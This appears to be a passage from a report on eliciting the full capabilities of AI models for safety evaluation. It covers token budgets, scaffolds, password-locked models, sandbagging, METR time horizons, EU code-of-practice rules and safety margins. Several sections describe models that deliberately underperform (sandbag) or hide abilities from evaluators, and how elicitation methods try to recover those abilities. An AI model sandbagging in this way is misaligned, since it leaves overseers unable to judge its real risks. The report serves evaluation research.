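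### Token budgets and scaffolds in 2026

More recent measurements show that the gap varies widely between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, and let them submit new answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget.

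| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

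The two large averages have ranges of about 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks may be small because the usual budgets were already generous. That can't explain the HealthBench result, because the budget there grew more than 600-fold.

What these gains mean depends on whether the user can check the answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half of the runs, the model also learned after each submission whether it was right. The larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The score with feedback is a fair guide to what the model could do for an attacker who can see whether a piece of code works, but it is too high for someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

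Computer security is the most worrying case. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their best possible performance remains unknown. Newer models also made better use of large budgets, especially on harder tasks. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

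*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that involve searching the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second splits the work among a planner that divides the task, an actor that carries out each part and a rater that checks progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it uses any tools.

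Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap on the harder tasks, 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. Opus's large gap seems to conflict with Madhwal and colleagues' finding that sub-questions helped strong models less, but Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, Opus might have done more of the planning itself.

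The 28-point figure also excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, which may also explain some of the gap. Even so, an evaluator who tried only one scaffold could have underestimated Opus by a wide margin.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Evaluators usually can't tell how much of a model's ability they have missed, because they don't know the true maximum. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose, training a "password-locked" model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers can check how much of that ability an elicitation technique recovers without the password.

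*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used circuit-breaking to make the ability harder to recover. This technique trains a model's internal states, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. They then compared prompting, further training (fine-tuning) and activation steering, which changes a model's internal states while it runs, as ways to recover the ability.

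On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the full ability of both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the circuit-broken model could do, so an evaluator who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't program. The tasks may differ because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a working program needs many correct tokens in a row. Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

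A deliberately hidden ability differs from one that a poor prompt masks. When ChatGPT returned an empty list for ChatIE's single prompt, it was probably trying to do the task and failing. Clearer definitions, room to reason or smaller questions can help in such cases. A password-locked model fails because it was trained to fail under certain conditions, and a clearer question doesn't necessarily change those conditions. The model may also get the sub-questions wrong, and those errors would look just like a real weakness in the sub-skills.

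Repeated failures are therefore weaker evidence if a model might be hiding something. In the earlier example, an evaluator started with a 50% belief that a model had an ability, and ten failed prompts reduced this to about 10%. Suppose the evaluator now splits the 50% into a 45% chance that the ability is only masked, so that each prompt has a 20% chance of revealing it, and a 5% chance that the model hides it from every prompt. After ten failures, the chance that the model has the ability is

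(0.45 × 0.107 + 0.05) / (0.45 × 0.107 + 0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 16%.

More failed prompts cannot bring this below 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. To lower it further, the evaluator needs a different kind of evidence, such as fine-tuning results.

A method that draws out hidden abilities in password-locked models may not work on a model that learned to hide an ability by itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag (deliberately underperform) because of goals they developed in training or because of reasoning about their situation. The paper's tests covered ten models, and those trained to sandbag all came from one base model.

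*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for the parts of a model responsible for sandbagging by comparing its internal activity when it hides an ability and when it doesn't. For this comparison, the paper used a simple technique that recovers part of the ability. It didn't use the password that unlocks the ability, because a real evaluator wouldn't know it, and one who did would have no need for elicitation.

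### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

Redwood Research describes the steps a developer would have to take before treating a test result as an upper limit on risk. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes an AI agent might secretly add to a company's code. The developer then builds similar test tasks, gets the model to do as well on them as it can, and uses the results to estimate the most harm it could do in real use. A flaw in any of these steps undermines the conclusion.

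Redwood separates two dangers that elicitation has to cover. The first is a person who uses or modifies the model to do harm. To limit this danger, a team of testers plays the attacker, and the developer has to show that the testers are at least as capable as the real attacker would be. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than any terrorist acting alone, but they can't match everyone who will ever work on a published model. Techniques will also improve. If the model stays on secure servers, the developer can repeat the tests as this happens and respond to any dangerous change. Otherwise, the developer has to forecast the improvements.

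The second danger is that the model behaves worse in real use than it did in the test. Prompting alone, using a version trained to follow all instructions, is enough only if the developer can list the plausible reasons for underperformance and show that each is unlikely or that training has removed it. Training probably removes a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because that reluctance shows up in many training examples. Sandbagging is harder to rule out, since a model could sandbag on only a few important tests.

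Redwood describes several kinds of evidence that a model is unlikely to be sandbagging. The model may be unable to think of the strategy, or its scores may follow the trend of earlier models and fall steadily as tasks get harder. Redwood judged that the models of the time weren't capable of selective sandbagging, but this needs rechecking for newer models.

If a developer can't rule out sandbagging, it can fine-tune the model on tasks similar to the test. Redwood argues that this works if the model would also have sandbagged on the training tasks and if the training then removes the behaviour. Both conditions can fail. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

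The training examples may also show worse work than the model can do. People write them to show how a person would do the task, but the best method for a model may be quite different. On one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Reinforcement learning can find such methods, but only if the model tries them and the graders can recognise good work. A model could avoid ever trying its best approach, and training could not then reinforce it.

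Tests with password-locked models help check these assumptions, and Redwood recommends hiding several kinds of ability. If fine-tuning recovers all of them, it will probably recover others. But researchers can only hide abilities that they already know how to bring out, so these tests can't show whether the model has a higher level of ability that nobody has seen.

### Checkable tasks and messier ones

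There is a good argument that the gap has narrowed on some tasks since Davidson and colleagues made their estimates, because developers have changed how they train models. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. When a computer can check the answers, as in coding and maths, the model can learn during training which ways of working bring out its abilities. Evaluators then have less hidden ability left to find, at least with token budgets similar to those used in training.

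This argument is much weaker when success is hard to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of METR's recent tests of judgement. In one, AI models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

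A low score on a messy task could mean that models lack judgement or that nobody has found a good way to elicit it. Evaluators can cautiously assume that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on messy tasks as it already does on checkable ones. This gives them a usable upper limit, but it may be far too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths that benchmark scores imply models can complete with those OpenAI and Google reported for internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

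Naam concludes that benchmarks overstate what models can do in practice. Poor elicitation is a less convincing explanation here, because these companies have expert staff and every reason to get good work from their own models. *Open-World Evaluations* points out that a task precise enough to put in a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, which can inflate scores. Benchmarks can therefore overestimate a model on everyday work while underestimating what a determined user could get from it on a particular task.

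### Tests that strong models have outgrown

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Long tasks are expensive to create, so there are few of them, and strong models now complete most of METR's. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times for some of the long tasks were also estimated rather than measured.

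An interval this wide is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model became dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, the estimate of 12 hours would seem reassuring even though the test had not ruled out 40. The method of analysis also affects the estimate more when so few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models by less.

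*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, going from 12 hours to the top of Cotra's interval would take about ten months.

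Harder tasks solve part of the problem, but they bring back the problem of elicitation. A task that takes a person several days gives a model many opportunities to fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as running out of tokens or misreading a tool's output. METR's older tasks were short enough for evaluators to find and fix many such failures. Each attempt at a longer task costs more, so evaluators can try fewer ways of asking.

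### Requirements in the EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains some of the most specific public requirements on elicitation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. They can also show compliance by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

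The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's elicitation rules, which are in Appendix 3.2. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its prompts, tools, scaffolding and amount of computation.

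These rules cover both of Redwood's dangers. Matching the abilities of likely attackers addresses misuse by people, and minimising deception addresses sandbagging. "State of the art" also means that the standard rises as methods improve. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. But even with the best available methods, a developer may not know how far the score is below the model's maximum.

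Outside evaluators need enough access to check the result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 require signatories to give evaluators access to the model's internal states and chains of thought, and to versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Access to those versions matters because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort.

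Evaluation results directly affect decisions about releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes how signatories must decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. Underestimating a model's capabilities in testing can therefore make an unacceptable risk look acceptable.

Developers were already using some of these methods in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight companies mentions flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and "pass@5" results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 67%. Reporting both figures shows how much of the score depends on repeated attempts.

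### Safety margins and their cost

Evaluators can't find the best possible way to prompt a model, so they can add a safety margin, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. The developer introduces protections at a lower level of ability than the one it considers dangerous. The size of the margin should depend on how much elicitation the evaluators have already done and how much more improvement is likely.

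To reduce the guesswork, METR's 2024 guidelines divide failures into "spurious" and "real" ones. A spurious failure, such as a refusal, a formatting mistake or a software bug, has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. Evaluators can repair a spurious failure and run the task again, or count it as a success. Real failures that remain after an honest attempt to fix them on practice tasks count against the model. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses that it had not tested.

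Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, and 20 of its 70 failures are spurious. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives a score of 50%. If the evaluators instead repair those 20 runs, and the model then succeeds in them as often as in the other 80, the score is 37.5%. Counting them as successes is quicker and more cautious, but here it overstates the model's ability by 12.5 percentage points.

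A fixed margin has a similar drawback. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60%, and better elicitation will add 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 11. (These figures are invented but similar in size to the FrontierMath gain.) If the gains follow a normal distribution, a model that scores 48% now has an even chance of eventually reaching 60%. A model that scores 30% has a chance of about 5%.

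Whether 5% is acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If releasing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold a model back when the chance of danger is above

1 / (1 + 19) = 5%.

The margin is then 30 points, and 19 of 20 models that score exactly 30% would never have become dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model would be 999 times as bad, the acceptable chance falls to 0.1% and the margin grows to 46 points. The developer would have to treat any model that scores above 14% as potentially dangerous.

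Holding back safe models deprives people of useful tools, including ones for defending computer systems. Frequent false alarms may also make developers and governments take later warnings less seriously. Using a single margin for every test would make this worse, because larger token budgets added about 12 points on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would let evaluators set the margin separately for each test.

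More elicitation before release also reduces the margin. If thorough testing left only 4 points of further improvement on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the 5% rule would require a margin of about 11 points instead of 30. The developer could then release models that score up to 49%.
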